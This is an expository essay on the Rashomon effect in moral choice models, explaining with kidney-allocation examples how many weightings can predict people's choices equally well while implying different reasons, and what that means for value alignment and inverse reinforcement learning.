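# When Many Models Predict Moral Choices Equally Well but Imply Different Reasons

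## Moral choice models and the Rashomon effect

A moral choice model is a formula that predicts which option a person will pick in a moral decision, such as which of two patients should get a donated kidney. Researchers show people many such cases, record their picks, and adjust the formula to reproduce them as closely as possible. Psychologists build these models to study moral judgement, and AI developers build them so that an automated system can decide roughly as the people it serves would want. Both usually also hope to learn what people care about and how much. This is difficult because several formulas can predict the same choices about equally well but attribute them to different considerations, a problem statisticians met long ago in other settings.

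Moral choice models are built from data on people's choices, which in most of this work are pairwise (between two options). Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 289 online workers to choose between pairs of fictional patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. These traits give eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Every worker judged all 28 pairs, which gave 8,092 choices.

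### From choices to weights

The usual model starts by turning each option into a list of numbers. Each number is a feature: the patient's age, say, or the years of life a transplant would add, or how many people depend on the patient. Write x_A for patient A's list and x_B for patient B's. The model also has one weight for each feature, and w stands for the list of weights. The probability that the person picks A is then

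P(choose A) = σ(w · (x_A − x_B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The model subtracts B's features from A's, then multiplies each difference by its weight and adds up the results (the dot stands for these last two steps). The sum is A's lead over B. The logistic function, σ, converts this lead into the probability that the person will pick A. A lead of 0 gives 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of −2 gives 0.12. The probability never reaches 1, however large the lead. For example, if A would gain four more years than B but has two fewer dependents, and the weights are 0.3 per year and 0.4 per dependent, then A's lead is 4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. Since σ(0.4) is about 0.60, the model predicts that the person will pick A about six times in ten.

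Statisticians call this logistic regression. It is also a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players with scores p_A and p_B, where A wins with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). The two formulas are the same when each score is e^(w·x). Freedman and colleagues illustrate the Bradley–Terry model with three patients. Out of 100 people, 63 prefer a to b, 72 prefer a to c, and 58 prefer b to c. The best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59. The predictions are slightly off because one score per patient is not enough to match all three percentages exactly.

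The simplicity comes from assumptions about the chooser, which Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) spell out in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. For example, the order in which the patients appear must not affect the choice, the effect of changing two features must follow from the effects of changing each alone, and each feature must count in proportion to its amount, so that a third dependent matters exactly as much as the first.

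People understandably read the weights as reasons, because a ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. In the example above, one dependent is worth 0.4 / 0.3, or about 1.3 years of life. Freedman and colleagues call the weights the "importance" of the attributes. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) apply the same reading to policy in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare the overall results of different ways of allocating donor hearts. The average weights, scaled to add up to 1, included 0.37 for life years gained per donor, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.04 for the distance a heart travels. The researchers concluded that life years had the highest priority and trained an allocation policy to maximise the weighted sum.

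But a weight is first a fact about the formula. Calling it a reason implies that the feature moved the person to this degree, and that they would have chosen differently had it been different. A feature can predict choices just by going along with whatever did move the person. The patients in Freedman and colleagues' survey had an age but no estimate of the years a transplant would add, so someone who favoured the 30-year-old might have been thinking of youth itself or of the longer life ahead. People think in both ways. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the public about kidney allocation. Many used age as a stand-in for life expectancy, while others worried that using age at all would be discrimination.

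The form of the model can also mislead. Cousins and colleagues simulated a decision-maker who gives one point to the patient with more life years to gain, one to any patient with dependents, and one to any patient who has waited more than six years, then adds random noise and picks the patient with the higher total. Ordinary logistic regression predicted 74% of the choices, compared with 76% for a model that can represent thresholds. Yet the regression gives weight to every extra dependent and every extra year of waiting, which the simulated decision-maker never does.

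### Scoring a model's predictions

Percentages like these measure predictive fit, which is how well a model predicts choices it was not fitted to. The researcher fits the model to some of the choices and compares its predictions with the rest. Cousins and colleagues held back 30% of each person's choices for testing and repeated this 20 times with different splits.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-back choices for which the model gave the higher probability to the option the person picked. Accuracy treats a prediction of 51% the same as one of 99%, whereas log loss takes the model's confidence into account. The loss for each choice is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person picked, with the minus sign dropped. Log loss is the average of these losses, and lower is better. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9, 0.693 when it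 is 0.5, and 2.303 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the average most.

In the heart study, each participant answered ten more questions after the fitting, and the fitted weights predicted 75.8% of those answers. That is a respectable score for six weights and about 40 questions per person. But it is evidence about the participants' reasons only to the extent that different weights would have predicted worse, because accuracy and log loss measure only the predictions, not the weights that produced them.

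### Many good models

Rival models often predict about equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same violent incident. By his definition, a class of formulas often contains many different ones with about the same minimum error rate.

Breiman was arguing against fellow statisticians who fitted a simple equation, checked that it passed the standard tests, and then used its weights to explain how nature worked. Two of them could do this with the same data and reach different conclusions, each convinced that their equation fit well. Suppose there are 30 variables and the analyst wants the best linear equation that uses five. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and typically many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman illustrated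 this with three such equations. No variable appears in all three, and only one appears in two of them. Decision trees and neural networks had the same problem. Removing 2 or 3% of the data at random could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error, and 100 runs of a small neural network from different random starting points ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) later measured the effect on real data in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. They fitted several kinds of model to a data set on loan defaults with 23 features. Logistic regression predicted 73.1% of outcomes and a two-layer additive model 73.8%, a difference well inside the margin of error. They then scrambled one variable, a measure of revolving debt, so that it carried no information. This raised the logistic model's loss by 23% but did not change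 the additive model's. The logistic model therefore relied on revolving debt to predict default and the additive model did not, although they were about equally accurate.

To study such rivals together one needs a definition of the group, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, supplied the usual one. Fix a model class F, such as all linear models on the given features. Fix a loss L, such as the error rate or log loss. Fix a reference model f* and a margin ε. The Rashomon set is then

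R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε },

or in words, every model in the class whose loss is at most ε above that of the reference model. Fisher and colleagues allow any benchmark as the reference; *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) uses the best-fitting model in the class, which is the more common choice and the one that matters here. The loss can be the expected loss over the whole population of cases or the average over the sample in hand. Only the second can be computed, and a model may belong to one set without belonging to the other.

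The data don't determine ε, and the choice of loss also matters because two models can have the same accuracy but noticeably different log loss. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, therefore define the set by a list of measures, each with its own threshold. Under either definition, membership means only that a model predicts well enough by a chosen standard. The set may or may not contain the model that matches the person's actual reasons.

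### A kidney example

In a hypothetical example, a person must give a kidney to one of two patients. Their rule is to choose the patient who would gain more years of life, but they misapply it at random in 10% of pairs. Some inconsistency is realistic. Keswani and colleagues took two of their interview cases from an earlier study because many of its participants had changed their answers when shown the same case again. Younger patients usually have more years to gain, and in this example the patient who would gain more is also the younger one in 98% of pairs.

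Two models explain the person's choices by entirely different reasons. Model G ("more years gained") predicts that the kidney goes to whoever gains more years, and Model Y ("the younger") predicts that it goes to whoever is younger. Both can be written in the standard formula. Each pair scores +1 on years gained if patient A gains more and −1 if B does, and youth is scored the same way. Model G has a weight of 2.20 on years gained and 0 on youth, which gives the patient who gains more years a 0.90 probability of being chosen. Model Y has a weight of 0 on years gained and 2.03 on youth, which gives the younger patient a probability of 0.884.

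| Pairs | Share of all pairs | G is right | Y is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient who gains more is the younger | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| The patient who gains more is the older | 2% | 90% | 10% |
| All pairs | 100% | 90.0% | 88.4% |

The 2% are the conflict cases, the only pairs for which the two models predict different choices. To get the overall gap, write c for the share of conflict cases and e for the person's error rate. Model G is right whenever the person follows the rule, so its accuracy is 1 − e. Model Y is right equally often outside the conflict cases, but within them it is right only when the person slips, so its accuracy is (1 − c)(1 − e) + ce. Subtract the second from the first:

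gap = (1 − e) − [(1 − c)(1 − e) + ce] = c(1 − e) − ce = c(1 − 2e).

With c = 0.02 and e = 0.1, the gap is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. The models' log losses are 0.325 and 0.359. If the loss is the error rate and G is the reference model, Y belongs to the Rashomon set for any margin of 0.016 or more.

The gap can never exceed c, so even a person who never slips would separate the models by only two percentage points. Slips shrink the gap further, to 0.8 percentage points at an error rate of 30%. This illustrates a more general explanation by Rudin (2025), who in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* traces the effect largely to noise, meaning outcomes that the features do not fully determine, and expects less of it where the features settle the answer. Within the conflict cases, the models are 80 percentage points apart, but overall accuracy hides this because it weights each kind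 of pair by its frequency.

### Near ties and exact ties

Models G and Y are in a near tie. The difference in fit is real but small, and with little data it may be invisible. If a person answered 28 pairs drawn at random from this population, as many as each of Freedman and colleagues' participants judged, there would be a 57% chance of meeting no conflict case at all. With 10,000 pairs there would be about 200 conflict cases, the person would favour the patient with more to gain in about 180 of them, and Model Y would be finished as an account of this person's choices. More data of the same kind settles a near tie, although it may take a great deal more than anyone has collected. (Why so many weightings end up this close is a matter of geometry, which the next section takes up.)

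Now suppose the younger patient gains more in every pair. Then c = 0 and the gap is 0, so the models make identical predictions in every case of the kind observed, and more such cases would not distinguish them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Consider two possible worlds that produce the same records, but in which a person prefers different actions. Any procedure that uses only the records must behave the same way in both worlds, so its chances of being right in the two add up to at most 1, and in at least one world it is right no more than half the time. A larger archive does not help, but a reliable statement from the person, an intervention, or a good argument for ruling out one of the worlds might.

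Some exact ties are harmless. Doubling every Bradley–Terry score changes neither the predictions nor the relative standing of the patients. Doubling every weight in the logistic formula preserves the ranking of the options, as Zilberstein and colleagues note for their linear model, and also the exchange rates between features. But it makes the predicted probabilities more extreme, so the two versions tie on accuracy but not on log loss. An exact tie matters when the tied models imply different reasons, as G and Y do when c = 0, or as different reward functions can when they produce the same behaviour. Equal scores on a test set can reflect either a near tie or an exact one, and telling which requires asking whether conflict cases could turn up in data of that kind.

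### When a system acts on the model

Suppose a hospital builds an allocation system on Model Y. As long as its patients resemble those in the data, the system will agree with the person's own choices 88.4% of the time, and a routine check will find little wrong. But in the conflict cases it always passes over the older patient with more years to gain, which affects about 200 people in every 10,000 decisions.

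Suppose the system moves to a hospital where many younger candidates have other serious illnesses, and the older patient now gains more in 30% of pairs. Model G still matches the person 90% of the time, but Model Y drops to 66%, since the gap between them is now 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Rudin and colleagues point out that the standard argument for treating equally good models as interchangeable assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Models can also diverge in this way when they make many decisions in sequence. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes policies that behaved identically while relying on features differently, then behaved differently once conditions shifted. This can happen even without noisy data. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, recounts experiments in which image classifiers differing only in their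 random starting values scored almost the same on ordinary tests, but their scores varied far more on pixelated pictures.

Differences in weights don't always have consequences like these. Freedman and colleagues used their patient scores to break ties in a simulated kidney exchange, and the most favoured type of patient received a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. When they replaced the scores with a nearly flat set in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the matches hardly changed. The matches in that system depended almost entirely on the ranking, so there would have been no point in arguing over the exact weights. The difference between Models G and Y does matter, because they rank some real pairs of patients in opposite orders.

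The hospital would also explain its decisions differently under the two models. A patient who asks why the kidney went to someone else would be told "the other patient stood to gain more years" under Model G and "the other patient is younger" under Model Y. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed would have called the second answer discrimination. Freedman and colleagues want a moral AI system to learn both that an act is wrong and what makes it wrong, partly because a controversial decision needs a justification people can understand. A system built on Model Y would give the patient a false account of the values it was meant to carry out, even in the 98% of pairs where the two models favour the same patient.

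## Why many weightings fit the same choices almost equally well

Models G and Y each put all their weight on one feature. A continuum of models between them splits the weight between years gained and youth. These models would predict the person's choices about as well, because the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from their best values in certain directions.

### The shape of the Rashomon set

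Take log loss as the measure of fit, and write ŵ for the weights that make it as small as possible. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, approximate the loss near ŵ by a Taylor expansion, which describes a smooth function near a point by its height, its slope and its curvature there. At the best weights the slope is zero in every direction, since otherwise a small step downhill would improve the fit. If one ignores the finer terms, only the height and the curvature remain:

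L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ).

Here w − ŵ is the list of changes to the weights, and the superscript T turns that list from a column into a row so that the product is a single number. H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which gives how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For the logistic model, it is the average over all pairs of p(1 − p) d dᵀ, where d is the difference between the two patients' features and p is the predicted probability of choosing patient A. A pair therefore adds curvature only along the direction in which its two patients differ, and adds the most when p is near 0.5. If paired patients rarely differ in some direction, moving the weights that way hardly changes the predictions, so the loss stays almost flat.

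The Rashomon set with margin ε now consists of all weights for which ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ) ≤ ε. With two weights this is the inside of an ellipse, and with more it is an ellipsoid, a ball stretched or squashed along its axes. The axes point along the eigenvectors of H, which are perpendicular directions in which the loss curves independently. Each has an eigenvalue, λ_i, which is the curvature in that direction. A step of length t along axis i raises the loss by ½ λ_i t², so the step that uses up the whole margin is

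t_i = √(2ε / λ_i).

The half-axis in a given direction is the distance from the centre of the ellipsoid to its surface. If one direction has a hundredth of the curvature of another, its half-axis is ten times as long.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that the ellipsoid is exact for linear regression with squared error. For the logistic model it is an approximation that gets less accurate further from ŵ. The logistic set has no exact formula, but *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) points out that it is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two members lies inside it. If a years-only weighting and a youth-only weighting both belong, so does every mixture of the two. Zhong and colleagues start with the Taylor ellipsoid, then adjust it to cover as much of the true set as possible while staying inside it.

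### Two correlated features

Suppose the data record each patient's years gained and youth, scaled so that the differences between paired patients have a standard deviation of 1 on each measure. Suppose also that the differences in years gained and in youth have a correlation of 0.95 (it is 0.96 in the example of Models G and Y) and, for simplicity, that p(1 − p) is 0.2 for every pair. The curvature matrix is then 0.2 times the correlation matrix, so its diagonal entries are 0.2 and its off-diagonal entries are 0.19.

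One eigenvector raises both weights together and has an eigenvalue of 0.2 × 1.95 = 0.39. The other raises one weight while lowering the other by the same amount, and its eigenvalue is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The ratio is 39 to 1. Since √39 is about 6.2, the Rashomon set is about 6.2 times as long as it is wide, whatever the margin. In terms of loss, if the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5, the approximation gives:

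| Weight on years gained | Weight on youth | Log loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0975 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0975 |

All four alternatives are equally far from the best weights, but the two that keep the total at 1 worsen the fit only a thirty-ninth as much as the other two. The choices therefore determine the total weight on the two features quite well but give very little information about how it is divided between them, which is what a researcher interested in the person's reasons wants to know. If the equal split were correct, it would take on average about 1,200 choices to favour it over the years-only weighting by odds of twenty to one. (Each choice adds 0.0025 to the logarithm of the odds, and the logarithm of 20 is about 3.) The participants in the heart study answered about 40 questions each. The calculated figures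 are slightly simplified, because p(1 − p) is smaller when one option in a pair is strongly favoured. Allowing for this would bring the ratio of the eigenvalues nearer to 30.

How much the remaining freedom matters depends on the pair in question. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, wanted advice for rejected loan applicants that would stay valid if the lender switched to an equally good model. They worked out how far the score of a single case can move across the ellipsoid. In the notation used here, A's lead over B can be anything within

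ŵ · d ± √(2ε dᵀ H⁻¹ d),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the curvature matrix. Take ε = 0.0025, so that the years-only and youth-only weightings just qualify. If A is one unit ahead of B on both features, the lead lies between 0.84 and 1.16, and the probability of choosing A between 0.70 and 0.76. If A is one unit ahead on years gained and one unit behind on youth, the lead can be anything from −1 to 1 and the probability anything from 0.27 to 0.73. Pairs as extreme as this would practically never occur in data with a correlation of 0.95, which is why the data settle so little about them.

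Correlated features also make more complicated models hard to interpret. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) generated data from rules they had written, trained models on the data, and applied SHAP and LIME, two popular tools for dividing a prediction among the features. They then checked whether the tools recovered the direction and relative importance of each feature in the true rule. Correlation between features contributed more to the errors than any other property of the data, and models with nearly identical accuracy could yield markedly different explanations. High predictive accuracy was necessary for a correct explanation but did not guarantee one. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 181 studies that used these tools, and in about 42.5% of them the researchers had treated the explanation of a model as evidence about the world.

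### Noise, missing features and other kinds of model

Inconsistent choices make rival weightings harder to tell apart. In the logistic model, a person who follows the same priorities less reliably has smaller weights in the same ratio. Smaller weights bring all the predicted probabilities closer to one half, so changing the priorities alters them less. If the best weights above were 0.25 and 0.25 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, moving all the weight onto years gained would worsen the fit by about 0.0007 instead of 0.0025.

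Rudin and colleagues describe an indirect way that noise produces near ties. Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from one sample to the next, and a complicated model is then more likely to fit chance features of the sample. Analysts who notice this switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share performs almost as well as the best one. On this account, near ties result partly from good practice, because the analyst has sensibly given up the models that could have fitted finer distinctions.

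An omitted feature acts partly like noise. Suppose a person gives years gained a weight of 1 and dependents a weight of 2, in standard units, and the two are uncorrelated. If the survey leaves out dependents, logistic regression will give years gained a weight of only about 0.65. Ordinary linear regression doesn't have this problem, as Gilbert and Miratrix explain in *Recovering Effect Sizes from Dichotomous Variables Using Logistic Regression*. Logistic regression fixes the variance of the unexplained part of the choice at π²/3, so more unexplained variation shrinks the weights. Fillmore-Patrick (2024), in *The Logit Model Measurement Problem*, concludes that if measurements must be comparable with one another, such weights aren't measurements. Two participants with weights of 0.65 and 1 may care equally about years gained, with the first also considering something the survey left out.

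Leaving out a feature unrelated to the others changes the exchange rates between features less than the weights themselves, because all the weights shrink by about the same factor. But if the omitted feature is correlated with a recorded one, the recorded feature picks up part of its weight, as age does when life expectancy is left out.

An ellipsoid also covers only one class of model with one list of features. Rudin and colleagues fitted seven kinds of model to the loan data described earlier, with accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. Scrambling an external estimate of credit risk raised the loss of boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, by 18%, but raised the loss of the two-layer additive model by only 1%. The two-layer model relied most on the number of recent credit inquiries. Rudin and colleagues also found that a single small tree, which uses features only in combination,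 and an additive formula, which uses no combinations, were both about 72% accurate. The moral equivalent would be two models that predict a person's choices about equally well, where one gives weight to dependents for every patient and the other does so only when the patients are about the same age.

### Pooling people who decide differently

A model fitted to many people's choices at once can fit them perfectly without describing how any one person decides. Suppose half the people decide only by age and favour the younger patient, while the other half decide only by who has more dependents. Suppose also that everyone misapplies their rule in 10% of pairs.

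| Patient A is | Age-only people who pick A | Dependents-only people who pick A | Everyone | Equal-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| younger, with more dependents | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| younger, with fewer dependents | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| older, with more dependents | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| older, with fewer dependents | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The model in the last column scores each feature as +1 or −1 and gives both features a weight of 1.10. It matches the pooled shares exactly, so no amount of pooled data will count against it. If its weights are read as reasons, they describe someone who trades age off against dependents and is completely torn when the two conflict, which is true of nobody in this population.

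Records of who gave which answer would reveal the mistake. Suppose each person sees two pairs in which the younger patient has fewer dependents. If everyone were torn, people would choose the same way both times in half of all cases. In this population they do so 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), because each person is following a definite rule. The percentages Freedman and colleagues used to illustrate the Bradley–Terry model are also pooled across people, so scores fitted to them cannot show whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided.

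### Equal, random and interchangeable weights

Psychologists came across flat losses in the 1970s, while comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) summarises results that Dawes and Corrigan published in 1974. In one of their data sets, 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures, including test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Linear models, each fitted to one student's predictions, did better, with an average correlation of 0.50.

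The usual explanation was that the model had captured the judge's underlying policy and left out the inconsistency. Dawes and Corrigan tested this by building 10,000 models that kept the sign of each weight, so that a better test score always counted in a student's favour, but drew its size at random. These models averaged 0.51, and a model with equal weights reached 0.60. Almost any weights with the right signs would have succeeded too, so the success of the judges' models was no evidence that the fitted weights were the judges' own.

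Dawes attributes the result to what von Winterfeldt and Edwards call a "flat maximum", meaning that changes in the weights near their best values barely change the output. Even if features X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.95, the correlation between the two sums is above 0.99.

Linear models can also approximate nonlinear rules. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson that Dawes describes, the value of an ellipse depended on its size i, eccentricity j and greyness k by the formula ij + jk + ik, so the effect of each property depended on the other two. The sum of the three properties correlated 0.97 with the true value. Dawes calls such models "paramorphic", Hoffman's word for models that reproduce a person's judgements without describing the mental process behind them.

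Wainer's *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) explains why equal weights do so well. With a single standardised predictor, the share of variance lost by using the wrong weight is the square of the error in the weight. If the correct weight is 0.9, any weight from 0.8 to 1 loses at most 1% of the variance. With several predictors, the loss is rᵀ R r, where r lists the errors in the weights and R is the predictors' correlation matrix. The weightings that keep this loss below a given limit again form an ellipsoid, this time for squared error.

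Wainer's theorem concerns k uncorrelated predictors whose correct weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. He calculated that replacing them all with 0.5 loses less than k/96 of the variance on average, but his proof omits the density of the uniform distribution from the integral, and the correct figure is k/48. For three predictors, the loss is still modest, at about 6% of the variance. The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the sign of each predictor's weight, and Wainer recommends equal weights only to people "interested solely in prediction".

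Equal weights are one of many weightings that fit well. Waller (2008), in *Fungible weights in multiple regression*, showed that with three or more predictors, any weighting other than the best one belongs to an infinite set of weightings that fit exactly as well as one another. Jones (2013), in *Fungible weights in logistic regression*, extended Waller's method to the type of model that researchers fit to choices.

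The differences can be large enough to change how the factors rank. *How can I generate fungible regression weights*, a guide from UCLA's Office of Advanced Research Computing, uses 200 students' scores in reading, mathematics and science to predict their writing scores. The best weights are 0.25 for reading, 0.32 for mathematics and 0.21 for science, and they explain 46.7% of the variance. Among weightings that explain 46.2%, one gives reading 0.35, mathematics 0.26 and science 0.17, so reading matters most. Another gives reading 0.15, mathematics 0.37 and science 0.25, so reading matters least. The predictions from both weightings have a correlation of 0.995 with those from the best weights.

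### Choosing the margin

The size of all these sets depends on the margin ε. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, suggest making the margin wide enough that the set probably contains the model that will perform best in use. One way is to base the margin on the uncertainty in the measured accuracy. If a model has an accuracy of 0.90 on 300 test choices, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or 1.7 percentage points. The true gap between Models G and Y is 1.6 points, so a margin of one standard error would include both.

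This makes the test look slightly weaker than it is, because G and Y are tested on the same 300 choices and can differ only on the conflict cases. The standard error of their difference is about 0.8 points, half the gap. But the comparison depends on only about six conflict cases, and one or two slips among them would leave the evidence weak.

For log loss with two weights and n choices, a rule of thumb from standard statistical theory is that a margin of about 3/n gives a set of weightings that contains the correct one 95% of the time, provided the model class is right. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, 300 choices give a margin of 0.01, and each weight can lie between about −0.5 and 1.5, so even its sign is uncertain. With 10,000 choices, the range narrows to between about 0.33 and 0.67.

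More data justify a smaller margin, but they do not shrink the set if the margin stays fixed. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) describes the limiting case, in which the set with a margin of zero shrinks to the true model alone if the class contains that model and the data grow without end. Data on moral choices rarely come close to meeting either condition. A person's real rule may well lie outside the class, and then a very small margin selects the best approximation in the class, whose weights can differ from the person's own.

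The measure of fit matters as well as the margin. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) compared sets of models with near-best loss, near-best ranking of cases from low to high risk, and near-best calibration (how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies). How much the models disagreed varied considerably with the measure used, because a small change in loss can accompany a large change in ranking. Marx and colleagues avoid committing to one margin, ε, by computing their measures of disagreement for every possible value and plotting the results, which at least makes a sudden jump visible.

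### Measuring how far the models differ

A researcher interested in reasons will want to know how much models in the Rashomon set can rely on each feature. Fisher and colleagues define a model's reliance on a feature as its loss when that feature is scrambled, divided by its ordinary loss. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature does not change the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the set.

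With the error rate as the loss, Model G errs in 10% of pairs, and in 50% when years gained is scrambled, so its reliance on years gained is 5. Model Y ignores years gained, so its reliance is 1. A set that contains both models has a range of at least 1 to 5 for years gained and, by the same calculation, at least 1 to 4.3 for youth. This person might therefore rely entirely on either feature or not use it at all. If the lower end of the range for some feature were well above 1, every good model in the class would have to use that feature, which would be evidence about the choices.

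Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending by an unpublished formula. They fitted flexible models to its scores and calculated how much a well-fitting model could rely on race, sex or stand-ins for them. They concluded that these were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This inference is sound only if at least one of the well-fitting models relies on them to the same degree as COMPAS does. Someone who draws conclusions about a person from models that fit their choices makes a similar assumption, usually without stating it.

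Model class reliance treats each feature separately. The lower end is 1 for both years gained and youth because a good model can drop either one, but the separate ranges don't show that it can't drop both. *Variable Importance Clouds* plots the importance of all features jointly, with one point for each good model, so that the trade-off is visible. Scrambling years gained while leaving age alone also produces implausible patients, such as a 30-year-old with almost nothing to gain, and a model's errors on them may reveal little about realistic cases. Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version, which isolates the information in a feature that the others don't already supply. They left open how to compute the range for neural networks.

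Marx and colleagues count predictions instead. Write h₀ for the baseline model, the one a developer would normally use, and h for any other model in the set. Then

ambiguity = the share of cases for which some h disagrees with h₀;

discrepancy = the largest share of cases on which any single h disagrees with h₀.

Ambiguity is at least as large as discrepancy, because rival models can depart from the baseline's predictions in different cases. On a public data set of COMPAS defendants, a model 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people. Across all models within that margin, the prediction for 44% of people depended on which model was used.

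Discrepancy has an upper limit. When two models disagree about a choice between two options, exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements can't exceed the sum of their errors. If the baseline has an error rate of e, discrepancy is at most 2e + ε. For Models G and Y the limit is 21.6%, but they disagree on only 2% of pairs, because both mostly err on the same pairs, where the person slipped.

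Both measures count a shift from 51% to 49% as a full disagreement but don't count a shift from 95% to 55% at all. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun therefore adapted them to probabilities, counting a conflict whenever a prediction moves by more than a chosen amount. In one medical data set, 35.3% of breast cancer risk estimates varied by at least 20% among near-best models. In *The Roads Not Taken*, Watson-Daniels (2024) later found that the ambiguous cases overlapped by more than half with the cases whose predictions changed when a model was retrained on updated data.

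Ambiguity and discrepancy miss differences in reasons that change no prediction in the data. Marx and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that label every training case the same way but rely on different features. If the younger patient always gained more, ambiguity and discrepancy would both be zero for G and Y, but model class reliance would still range from 1 to 5.

For some simple classes of model, an algorithm can list every member of the set, so there is no need to approximate the set or search it for extremes. Rudin and colleagues describe a program called TreeFARMS that finds every small decision tree whose loss, including a penalty for size, is below a given threshold. One such list for the COMPAS data contains 1,365 trees. A researcher can use the list to compute any of the measures above exactly, or to look for trees that never use a particular feature. The length of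 the list is a poor guide to the variety of reasons in it, because two trees that differ only in splitting patients at age 40 or age 41 count separately. And if a person weighs considerations by degree and adds them up, every small tree on the list may describe that person badly.

Wang and colleagues tested whether near-best models are more likely to be right when they agree. In their simulations, models that agreed about the importance of the features tended to be correct about it, whereas agreement about predictions was much less informative. Researchers can therefore use agreement about importance as a check without knowing the true rule. The check can still fail if all the models lack the same information, as they would in a survey that records age but not years gained.

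## Ties that more data of the same kind cannot break

Observing more choices eventually separates two models that are nearly tied, but not two that are exactly tied. The kidney example had an exact tie only because the younger patient happened to gain more years in every pair. When choices have later consequences, exact ties arise routinely, and they remain even if a researcher has watched a person many times in every situation that person could face.

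### Inferring rewards from behaviour

A person who lies today may be distrusted tomorrow. Researchers model choices with later consequences like this as a Markov decision process. Its states are the situations a person can be in, and its actions are what the person can do in them. The transition probability p(s'|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'. The reward function r(s,a) measures how much the person values taking action a in state s. A reward counts β times as much for each step it is delayed, where β is the discount factor. The person tries to make the sum of these discounted rewards large.

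Anyone who knows the reward function can calculate the behaviour, but two fields infer the reward function from the behaviour. Economists call this dynamic discrete choice, and AI researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both. Economists mostly want to predict responses to untried policies. For example, Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records give little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Economists inferred what Danish car owners value and calculated that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off. AI researchers want a reward function that a machine can pursue in new situations. In the largest application Rawat and Rust know of, Google researchers used 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic,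 distance, hills, safety and scenery. Both fields therefore need a reward function that is right outside the situations that produced the data.

The standard model in both fields consists of three equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β·E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ e^(Q(s,a)), summed over the actions available in s

P(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

Q is the value of an action including everything that follows from it, V is the value of being in a state, and E averages over the states that might come next. The last equation gives the probability of each action. When there are two options, β = 0, and r is the weighted sum of features, it reduces to the logistic formula for kidney choices.

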